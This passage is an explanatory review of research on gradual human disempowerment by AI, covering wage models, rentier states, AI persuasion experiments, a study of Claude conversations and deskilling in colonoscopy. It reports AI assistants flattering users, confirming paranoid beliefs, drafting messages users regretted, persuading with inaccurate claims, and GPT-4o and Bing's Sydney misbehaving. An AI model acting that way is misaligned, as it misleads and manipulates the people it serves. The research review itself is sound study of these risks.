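Both men were mostly discussing what happens to owners, so their agreement doesn't settle what happens to everyone else. The pricing experiments suggest that an AI that serves a company's shareholders perfectly can still overcharge customers. People who own no shares need some other protection, such as their bargaining power as workers and citizens.

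### Efficiency and autonomy

Christiano's calculation about reinvestment assumes that owners can still use what they own. Richard Ngo questions this kind of reasoning in his March 2026 essay *economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*. He names Christiano and Shulman among the thinkers who often apply economic ideas to advanced AI. Ngo uses "autonomy" to mean roughly the ability of a person or group to survive and pursue their plans even when others act against them.

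Gains in efficiency are easy to count, but a loss of autonomy may not show up until there is a conflict. Ngo gives the example of free trade, which made goods cheaper but moved so much manufacturing abroad that even most American military supply chains depend on Chinese production. Economists usually consider the effect of one more trade, whereas political power depends on what each side could do in the worst case. Ngo acknowledges that mutual dependence may make war less likely, but thinks the United States has become much more dependent in this respect than China has.

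A tax on the value of land has a similar effect on a smaller scale. Economists like the tax because it pushes owners to use land profitably. A group that runs a community hall would owe as much as a shop on the same site. Nobody would forbid the hall, but the group would no longer be free to ignore the market, because it would have to earn more money or leave.

The same reasoning applies to the two firms. The table includes the 4 million a firm gains by dropping oversight, but not the firm's ability to operate if the software fails or its supplier turns hostile. A firm that keeps enough trained staff to run its warehouses by hand pays for them every year and may never need them. Under strong competition, cutting those staff is an obvious way to save money, but once they have gone, the firm has little choice but to accept its supplier's terms.

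Ngo presents his five cases as ideas readers may have missed, not as proofs. The case about AI is the least developed: he lists economic ideas about advanced AI and mostly leaves readers to work out the objections. Commenters on the essay pointed out that economics has absorbed a good deal of political thinking since the 1970s. Ngo concedes that people who think in economic terms did well at predicting AI's spread and the huge investment in it.

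One of his explanations for that success is that economic factors may matter most in the short term, while institutions are fairly stable, and political factors may matter most over longer periods. This bears on Christiano's calculation because an economy that grows 10,000-fold is unlikely to keep its institutions unchanged. An owner whose share has fallen by only a third would be immensely rich, but only if a court could still enforce the claim.

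## Would economies and states still serve people they no longer need?

Owners can enforce a claim only if a court will hear it, and courts need a government that has some reason to keep them open. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people largely because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI could replace people in these roles, companies and governments would have less reason to serve them, even if no AI system sought power or disobeyed anyone.

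Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures today broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems aligned deliberately, for example by voting, and also without trying, because the systems run on human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
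4. Some systems already reward harmful behaviour, and AI may be better than people at earning those rewards.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to feed themselves. That would be an existential catastrophe.

Explicit alignment is people deliberately making institutions serve them, through votes, boycotts and strikes. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because the institutions need their labour, taxes, spending or consent. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit alignment because nobody has ever lived without it. Explicit alignment can depend on it, since a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. Votes may be similar, if a government that ignored an election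 would have to worry that people would stop paying taxes and policing the streets.

The first step is fairly modest because it doesn't require existing institutions to be fair. The argument depends mostly on the third step, which is hard to test because no large society has ever run without human labour.

### Earning and spending

In the United States, about 60% of GDP (the value of everything the country produces) has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. The figures overlap because one counts income and the other purchases. Kulveit and colleagues use them to describe a loop in which people earn money mainly by working and spend it on what they want, which gives companies a reason to produce it. Someone who buys a coffee benefits from the work of farmers, lorry drivers and baristas, most of whom do it for the pay.

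Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left more complex ones to people. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but somebody has to know what to calculate. AI may become able to do both kinds of task, which would leave displaced workers without more complex work to move into.

Competition gives companies one reason to replace people, as in the production web. Kulveit and colleagues add several others. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas every new accountant needs years of training. Companies also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for human workers, while software has few equivalent costs. Expectations can also be self-fulfilling. If students think software will soon do all translation, fewer of them will train as translators, and companies will then have to rely on the software.

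The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people live well on dividends or state benefits while the economy grows quickly. But AI systems make a growing share of the decisions and control a growing share of the resources, until almost all economic activity serves purposes that have nothing to do with people.

In the absolute version, people can't meet their basic needs even though the economy looks rich. AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and companies stop making goods for people with little money. Entertainment might stay cheap while food becomes unaffordable. The abandoned farmland in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario is an extreme case.

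### Why wages could rise before they collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how wages could change on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task people can. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank these by how hard they are for a machine, which they suggest measuring by the computing power required. People can do all the tasks, but machines can do only those below a difficulty threshold, which rises over time. Production needs every kind of task, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another.

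A small invented economy shows how this works. It has one unit of labour, L, and three units of machinery, K. Machines can do a share a of the tasks. If the tasks substitute for one another fairly poorly (an elasticity of substitution of one half), the model's equations simplify to

output Y = 1 / (a²/K + (1 − a)²/L)

wage = Y² × (1 − a)²/L².

These formulas apply until a reaches 75%. Beyond that point, output stays at 4 and the wage at 1.

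| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.71 | 1.65 | 96% |
| 50% | 3.00 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 60% | 3.57 | 2.04 | 57% |
| 75% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 100% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 25% |

Automation helps workers at first, because machines take over some tasks and people concentrate on those only they can do. Later, too many workers compete for the tasks that remain. When machines can do 75% of the tasks, an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra machine does, even though a quarter of the tasks still need people. The wage is then back where it started, although output has quadrupled.

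More machinery can delay the fall in wages. With nine units instead of three, the wage at 75% would be 4. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. But once machines can do everything, the wage is 1 no matter how many machines there are, because an employer can always use a machine instead of a person.

Korinek and Suh simulate four futures. In one, some tasks always remain too hard for machines, and wages rise forever at about the pace rich countries have seen over the past century. In two others, machines can do everything within 20 years or within five. The economy grows about ten times faster, especially in the five-year version, but wages collapse. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek's shorter account of the model, describes a case in which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. In the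 fourth future, AI quickly takes over many tasks, perhaps most office work. Wages collapse but recover once there is enough capital, because many harder tasks still need people.

A country could therefore see wages rise for years and conclude that AI was good for workers, shortly before wages collapsed. In the invented economy, workers' share of income falls from the start, so it gives an earlier warning than wages do.

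The model can't show when or whether any of this will happen. The speed of automation is an assumption, and the periods of 20 and five years come from a 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. People might also reserve some jobs for humans, such as priest and judge. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even after machines can do everything.

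In the basic model, the same household does all the work and owns all the machinery, so a collapse in wages doesn't make it poor. Real people would suffer or benefit depending on how much of the machinery they owned.

### What the job market can show

The stability of labour's share of income over the past century is weak evidence about the future, because no machine in that period could do most office work. A fall in the share would fit the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, but also other explanations, such as companies with little competition charging higher prices. The fall might also be temporary. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which argues for research on taxing AI use, points to Engels' pause during the first industrial revolution. From about 1790 to 1830, output per worker rose rapidly while real wages stagnated. Displaced workers eventually found jobs in the new factories,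 but the pause lasted most of a working life.

Young workers may be the first affected. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) predict "pyramid replacement", in which companies stop hiring at entry level and then lay off people at successively higher levels. Irwin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a relative decline in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, but no similar decline among experienced workers in the same jobs.

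This fits the first stage of pyramid replacement but is little evidence about the later ones. A gap between occupations could be partly due to other causes, such as a slump in hiring at technology companies. Employment is also only a rough measure of influence, because a 23-year-old who can't find work as a programmer has less money and bargaining power than she expected but still has the same vote.

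Investment figures and counts of companies that use AI are harder to interpret. According to a 2026 White House report that Irwin and colleagues cite, AI investment raised US GDP by 1.3% in the first half of 2025. This shows that investors expect much from AI, but building data centres also employs people. A company counts as a user of AI whether it uses the software to draft emails or to decide whom to hire. Only the second use takes a decision away from people, so a rising number of users may or may not mean that people are making fewer decisions.

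### What a state needs its citizens for

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about governments. States have needed educated workers, willing soldiers and people who pay taxes without constant force, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even autocracies have responded to this need. Authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education, which helped bring about democracy two generations later.

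Suppose a government spends 100 on schooling, which adds 400 to the pupils' taxable wages over their working lives. At a tax rate of 30%, it gets back 120, so it gains 20 even if it doesn't care about the pupils. If AI makes most of their skills less valuable, the same schooling might add only 100 to their wages. The government would then get back 30 and lose 70. It might still be rich from taxing AI companies, but that revenue wouldn't depend on the schools.

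Governments have reasons other than economic need to serve people. They spend heavily on retired people, most of whom cost them more than they pay in tax. Retired people vote, and younger voters have reason to support this spending because they have parents and expect to grow old. A democracy would therefore not abandon people just because they lost their economic value, unless their votes also stopped influencing the government.

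Kulveit and colleagues describe how a state could stop serving its citizens. In their scenario, elections continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. AI also drafts and interprets so much law that citizens need AI to understand it. Officials use AI because it is cheaper and more consistent than human staff, and because rival countries use it. Rulers have another reason to use it, because an AI system that works as intended doesn't take bribes or build its own power base.

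Police and soldiers are an especially important case because every ruler so far has needed people to enforce orders, and those people can refuse or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Automated forces would remove this check, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they start. This failure is less clearly non-violent because the threat of force would remain, although a state that can prevent all resistance may seldom have to use violence.

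State benefits could replace lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this shifts the burden from the economy to the state. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and cooperative, but it gains power over them when they depend on its payments instead.

### Is the comparison with oil states fair?

Some governments already get much of their money without taxing their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most depend on oil revenue. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, Jan Kulveit compares them with future states run mostly by AI. He thinks oil states tend to be authoritarian because they don't need most of their citizens' taxes or votes.

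Drago and Laine call the AI version of the resource curse the "intelligence curse". They argue that once AI can replace workers, governments and companies lose their incentive to invest in people. In their example, many parents would still want a human teacher, but that wouldn't save the job if nobody with money had a reason to fund the school. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, while oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

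The comparison depends on whether oil protects autocrats. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) reviewed the research and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some types of corruption.

The best-known challenge is *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011). Simple comparisons between countries can mislead, because lasting differences between them could explain both their reliance on oil and their form of government. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, with data going back to 1800, and found no systematic sign of a resource curse.

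*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the relationship changed around 1980. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democratic more than twice as often. When only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person counted as oil producers, the others became democratic five times as often.

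They attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept contracts that were better for the state. Most of Haber and Menaldo's data comes from before the 1970s, and for much of that time hardly any country produced significant amounts of oil.

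Andersen and Ross also criticise how Haber and Menaldo interpreted the histories of 53 resource-rich countries. Most of these countries had become somewhat more democratic, which Haber and Menaldo took as evidence against a resource curse. But countries without oil made much more progress towards democracy over the same period.

Ross wrote the review and co-wrote the reanalysis, so the two aren't independent. Still, the reanalysis is persuasive, because oil money can hardly free a government from depending on its citizens if the government never receives it. The same would be true of AI profits, and Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational technology companies can move their profits to low-tax countries. Many governments might therefore lose taxes on wages without gaining much from AI, which would leave them short of money and still dependent on their citizens.

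The research on oil mostly concerns why autocracies stay autocratic, which is a different question from whether an established democracy would stop serving its people. Norway, the usual counterexample, was a stable democracy with a capable civil service long before it found oil. Drago and Laine report that its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. They also cite research suggesting that countries that were already fairly democratic avoided the political damage oil did elsewhere.

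Norway gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil, so its government still depends on people who work and pay taxes. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can handle a large income from resources, but weaker evidence about a state that hardly needs its citizens' work.

Autocracies also differ in how widely they share resource income. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year. In Oman, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they fear a revolt. Given Oman's record, Irwin and colleagues go too far when they list it among the oil states where most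 citizens live in abject poverty.

Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil states still need some people to run the industry, the army and the civil service, and they have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could do those jobs and wouldn't run out. If some rulers were generous because they feared revolt, automated security forces would weaken that motive too. These inferences are reasonable but still untested.

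### Power for a few people

If most people lose their influence, power could go to the people who own AI companies or run governments rather than to AI.

In a hypothetical country of 100 people, everyone earns the same wage. One person owns half of the capital, 49 people share the other half, and 50 own none. If wages make up 60% of all income, the 50 people without capital receive 30% of it and the richest person about 21%. If wages fall to 10%, the 50 receive 5% and the richest person about 45%. Nobody has seized property or broken a law. If the economy has also grown tenfold, the 50 people have more money than before, but they have lost most of their influence over what the economy produces, which makes this a case of relative disempowerment.

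Politics could reinforce the change. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies has a strong reason to listen to them and much less reason to listen to anyone else. Drago and Laine think existing hierarchies could become permanent because people without wealth could no longer work their way up. Unlike a coup, this could happen without anyone planning it.

Spreading ownership would help with income, but it wouldn't necessarily spread control. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) points out that many small investors own shares through mutual funds, whose managers cast the shareholder votes with limited insight into what the investors want.

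### Could people keep control through ownership, votes and AI advisers?

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that people may stop earning wages but doubts that humanity as a whole would lose control. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, companies can keep making more AI systems until competition pushes those wages to a minimum. Governments could also tax AI income at over 50% and give the money to people. Davidson sees no reason why competition would lead to AI systems owning property, since an owner can let AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits.

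He argues about states, much as Carl Shulman did about the production web, that aligned AI advisers could warn the few people in charge. Those people would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Other people could have AI advisers to invest their money and represent their political interests.

A gradual problem would leave time to understand and fix it with AI's help. Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since a well-aligned system might make better decisions than people.

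He therefore expects power to become concentrated in a few people. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This estimate comes from rough notes that took him a couple of days, and he gives no calculation for it. He also tried to make the best case for the other side and found it more convincing than he had expected. In one version, companies sell advisers that flatter their customers because customers prefer them, and eventually even the companies' own leaders have no adviser that will warn them.

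Kulveit replied in the comments that income from shares or taxes still depends on a state that protects property and passes on the money. Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state. Another participant pointed out that someone who loses their savings today can still work, while a pensioner who loses a pension might starve. The participant also noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic at the time. This last point is a good objection to the idea that everyone could live on investments, but it supports Davidson's prediction that a few people would become very powerful.

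Kulveit also argued that people may keep formal power but lose real power. The British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, although the king no longer decides how the government spends it. Similarly, a ministry's AI might serve the ministry rather than the minister. Davidson asked why ministers wouldn't notice this and change the AI's instructions.

A commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power peacefully. Charles I was executed after a war with Parliament, James II lost his throne, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what could happen to them. On this reading, the example looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. The commenter added that persuasion played some part, since aristocrats read commoners' arguments for giving the people more power.

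One of Kulveit's co-authors answered Davidson's question more directly, suggesting that leaders might see what is coming and accept it. A ruler could agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let an AI system take over afterwards. Others would then have to accept similar deals to keep up. This could happen without anyone being deceived, but only if powerful people care very little about what happens after them.

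The disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicting wishes tolerably well. Davidson would worry much less about it in that case. Neither claims that such AI would automatically serve people who have no part in controlling it.

*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a later post by one of the paper's authors, argues that giving everyone a loyal AI adviser would not prevent gradual disempowerment. Companies and governments would have AI advisers too, and could pay for better ones. Someone who sues a large corporation today faces better lawyers, but those lawyers are human, and she might outwit them. If she relied on a cheap AI system against the corporation's best one, she would probably lose. A corporation's systems could also share information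 and follow one plan, while millions of personal advisers would pursue different aims.

This prediction has little evidence behind it. The author's research group had tried to study how AI systems of different strengths bargain, but had almost stopped for lack of money. In the comments, a reader asked why companies would do anything catastrophic for their own shareholders, the same question Christiano had asked Critch. The post doesn't answer it, although its argument is strong enough for people who own no shares. It concludes that personal advisers would help somewhat, but that people would also need a state that tries to empower its citizens, which a state would have less reason to do if it no longer needed them.

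## How could AI weaken culture, knowledge and judgement?

People can protect themselves with votes, strikes and AI advisers only if they can tell what is happening to them and know what they want. Both depend on culture, which Kulveit and colleagues define broadly to include beliefs, habits and values as well as art and media. They treat culture as a third system alongside the economy and the state, and argue that, like the economy, it has served people partly because it could not survive without them.

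### Ideas that don't need people

Kulveit and colleagues describe culture in terms of evolution. Recipes, religions and political slogans compete for a place in people's minds, and the ones that people remember and repeat survive. Some spread because they help the people who hold them. Others are more like parasites and spread by coercion or by exploiting psychological weaknesses.

Even a parasitic idea has needed human hosts, and it would die out if it destroyed them all. This limited the harm it could do. A sect that forbids its members to have children must keep recruiting or disappear. A society that adopts a ruinous ideology tends to lose out to its rivals, and the ideology declines with it. The limit was always loose, since ideologies have driven people to suicide and genocide.

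AI could make culture less dependent on people because it can create, select and spread ideas. In an extremist movement, for example, AI systems could write the posts, choose which ones to promote and argue with newcomers. The movement could then continue recruiting even if every human member left. The printing press and the video camera changed how ideas spread, but neither could have kept a movement going without people.

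AI could also spread harmful ideas faster than people learn to resist them. Societies learned slowly and painfully to be wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media. AI could test huge numbers of versions of a conspiracy theory and find the most convincing one before people had learned to resist it. This could happen even if the software were designed only to produce what people like.

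Cultural disempowerment can be relative or absolute. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the relative kind with the Indigenous peoples of North America. Modern tools help their artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures remain marginal within the states they live in. All human culture might end up similarly marginal. In the absolute kind, people can no longer understand the culture around them, or they become a resource that AI systems use in ideological conflicts.

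The nearest thing to a real example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) claims that AI training, not people, propagated Sydney, but many people helped by choosing to share those conversations. Sydney is therefore better evidence that AI can store and reproduce a cultural pattern than that AI can sustain one without people.

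Sahoo also argues that cultural loss is harder to notice than losing a job, because culture shapes what people want. They may not mind a change that leaves them worse off. Someone who grew up with AI companions, for example, might never miss having friends. This argument is plausible but hard to test, because people could be content either because nothing is wrong or because they don't miss what they have lost. A change in values also isn't always harmful. Kulveit and colleagues point out that many earlier cultures would have found the modern Western idea of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible.

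Nobody has yet observed an idea that outlived its human followers. Researchers can measure smaller effects, such as how well AI changes people's minds.

### How persuasive is AI?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them, without being told which it was. Afterwards, they rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

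The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control conversation.

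| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation.

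Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. This is probably more worrying for the quality of public knowledge than AI's lead over the debaters. If the audience won't catch the errors, a persuasive system's accuracy depends mostly on the people who build and run it.

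In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence. So AI can change what people do as well as what they say, at least when little money is at stake.

Most of the persuasive effect faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, the team could no longer detect any effect on donations.

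A lasting shift of two points could decide a close election, but it falls far short of a population losing its own judgement. The participants were paid to spend a quarter of an hour talking to a stranger, and most people would ignore a message from a political campaign. But each experiment measured the effect of short conversations, whereas some people talk to a chatbot every day. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

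Persuasion can also improve people's beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and a 2026 study, also led by Costello, which found that language models can convince people to believe them. Together, the studies suggest that the technology has no inherent bias towards truth or falsehood and that the outcome depends on who uses it. Cheap persuasion might help a small charity compete with a rich one. But if every campaign used the same few models, the companies that own them could gain influence by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

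### Letting an assistant decide

Many people ask AI for advice when no one is trying to persuade them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harm in these ordinary conversations. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, the chatbot they studied. The other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They define people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly describe the forest as degraded scrubland, pressure the person into ranking jobs above wildlife, or draft a letter to the council that doesn't express the person's real view.

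This definition concerns how people act within their circumstances, not how much power they have. Prisoners can be empowered in this sense if they understand their situation and act on their own values. The definition is therefore much narrower than the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Researchers can't tell someone's true values from a chat, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured *potential* disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, judgements or actions. They analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of the human's.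 Being within one level is a generous standard on a four-level scale, so the figures are rough.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

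The typical problem was flattery, and the assistant rarely made things up outright. Some users described ordinary events, such as a technical glitch, as proof that someone was watching them, and the assistant replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Others asked it to write complete messages to a partner and apparently sent them unchanged.

Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Some users in the second group had sent a message the AI had drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures may be too low, because someone who regrets following advice may not return to the chatbot to say so.

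Users tended to like the conversations that put them at risk. In a separate sample of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values, and many of those users had expressed regret. Developers who train models on such ratings may reward the harm, much as OpenAI did when thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

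Sharma and colleagues tested this concern on one of the models that score an assistant's responses during training. They gave it up to 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering users. Choosing the highest-scoring response did not change the share of disempowering responses much. This is a better result than raw user ratings would suggest, but it also means that this part of training did little to prevent the problem.

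In the rated sample, conversations with disempowering potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't explain the rise. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed.

The study also had no comparison group. Someone who suspected their neighbours of spying may have done so before the chat, and a loyal friend might also have agreed with them. The study did not count how many people the advice helped, either. About a quarter of users who depended heavily on Claude had no working support from other people, so their alternative may have been no advice at all. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that AI can offer patience, mentoring and therapy on a scale that human providers could never match.

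These cases would lead to a society-wide loss of judgement only if their effects built up and spread. Sharma and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. A person who acts on a distorted belief ends up in circumstances shaped by it, and makes their next decision from there. At work, teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' decisions no longer reflected their human members' values. But the researchers examined conversations one at a time, so they couldn't follow anyone long enough to observe either process.

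### Do people lose skills they hand over?

Losing a skill does not always disempower people. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a traveller who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Losing a skill becomes a problem when people need it to see the world accurately, judge what matters or act on their values. It also matters if the machine might fail or make mistakes that only a skilled person would notice.

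Some of the best evidence on deskilling, the loss of a skill through disuse, comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues examined how doctors at four Polish centres performed without such software after they had started using it.

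The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies without AI by 19 experienced doctors. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The review found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill through AI.

The drop may have other causes. Nobody assigned patients at random, and adenomas might have been less common among the patients in the second period. For example, if the doctors preferred to use AI on the patients most likely to have adenomas, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences and still found a decline, but three months on either side of the change is too short to rule out a seasonal effect or an existing trend.

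A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The study counted procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm, so its percentages are only loosely comparable with the Polish ones.

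| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Their rate also looked higher afterwards, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for patients' age and other factors. Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss, although they had expected the doctors to learn from the software and keep some of the benefit.

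The Norwegian study was better designed, since it was planned in advance and compared the same doctors over a longer period. But it had no separate control group, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the final phase. Both results may also be right. The Norwegian measure left out the smallest growths, where AI helps most, so doctors could have become worse at spotting those without the figures changing. The Polish doctors were also working in centres that had just made AI routine, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors may lose concentration more easily when they know they will have the software again for the next patient.

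Automation bias is a different problem, which occurs while the machine is running. It is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own eyes. A doctor with this bias might stop looking closely at any part of the screen that the software hasn't marked. If this happens in colonoscopy, it doesn't seem to outweigh the benefits of AI, at least in trials. According to the review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, randomised trials consistently show that doctors miss fewer adenomas with AI. But they also remove more harmless growths, and nobody yet knows whether finding more very small adenomas prevents deaths.

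Evidence from outside medicine is similarly mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Landes, Francis and Everett which, according to its title, found that people defer to moral advice from AI, "but not blindly". They also cite work from the same year by Luettgau and colleagues, who found that conversations with AI increase political knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches. That is a benefit, but someone can learn facts from a chatbot and still get worse at finding and checking them alone.

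Two studies of 32 doctors can't show that a society is losing its judgement. Spotting growths is a narrow visual skill, and a concerned hospital can count what its doctors find and ask them to do some procedures without AI. Judging whether a law is fair or a source is honest is harder to test, so if people became worse at it, they would have no similar measure of the decline.

### Will people start to think alike?

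AI could also narrow the range of ideas even as it helps each person who uses it. Suppose 100 students ask the same assistant for help with a short story. Every story might improve, but 30 of them might have the same twist. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) cites experiments that found less variety in writing and creative ideas, and others in which people's opinions became less varied. Qiu, He and colleagues, who wrote the paper, caution that much of the evidence about how people and AI influence each other comes from artificial laboratory tasks.

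Qiu and colleagues hypothesise that feedback between language models and their users could end in lock-in, a state in which one set of beliefs dominates and other views can no longer displace it. In their account, a model learns from what people write and repeats it to them. People become more confident in it and write it again, and the next model learns from that.

In their mathematical model, a number of people, n, try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes their own slightly inaccurate measurements and also consults an AI, which forms its view from everyone's beliefs. The AI gives each person's belief a weight a, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight b, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own. People don't realise that the AI's answer already includes their own opinion, so they count the same evidence twice. The group becomes certain of a false answer if

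n × a × b > 1.

The left side shows how much a belief is amplified each time it passes from the people to the AI and back. If it equals 0.9, the influence of an early mistake shrinks to about 0.5% of its original strength after 50 rounds, and new measurements correct it. If it equals 1.1, that influence grows to about 117 times its original strength, faster than new measurements can correct it. With 100 people, both weights need only be slightly above 0.1 for this to happen, so even quite sceptical people could end up locked in.

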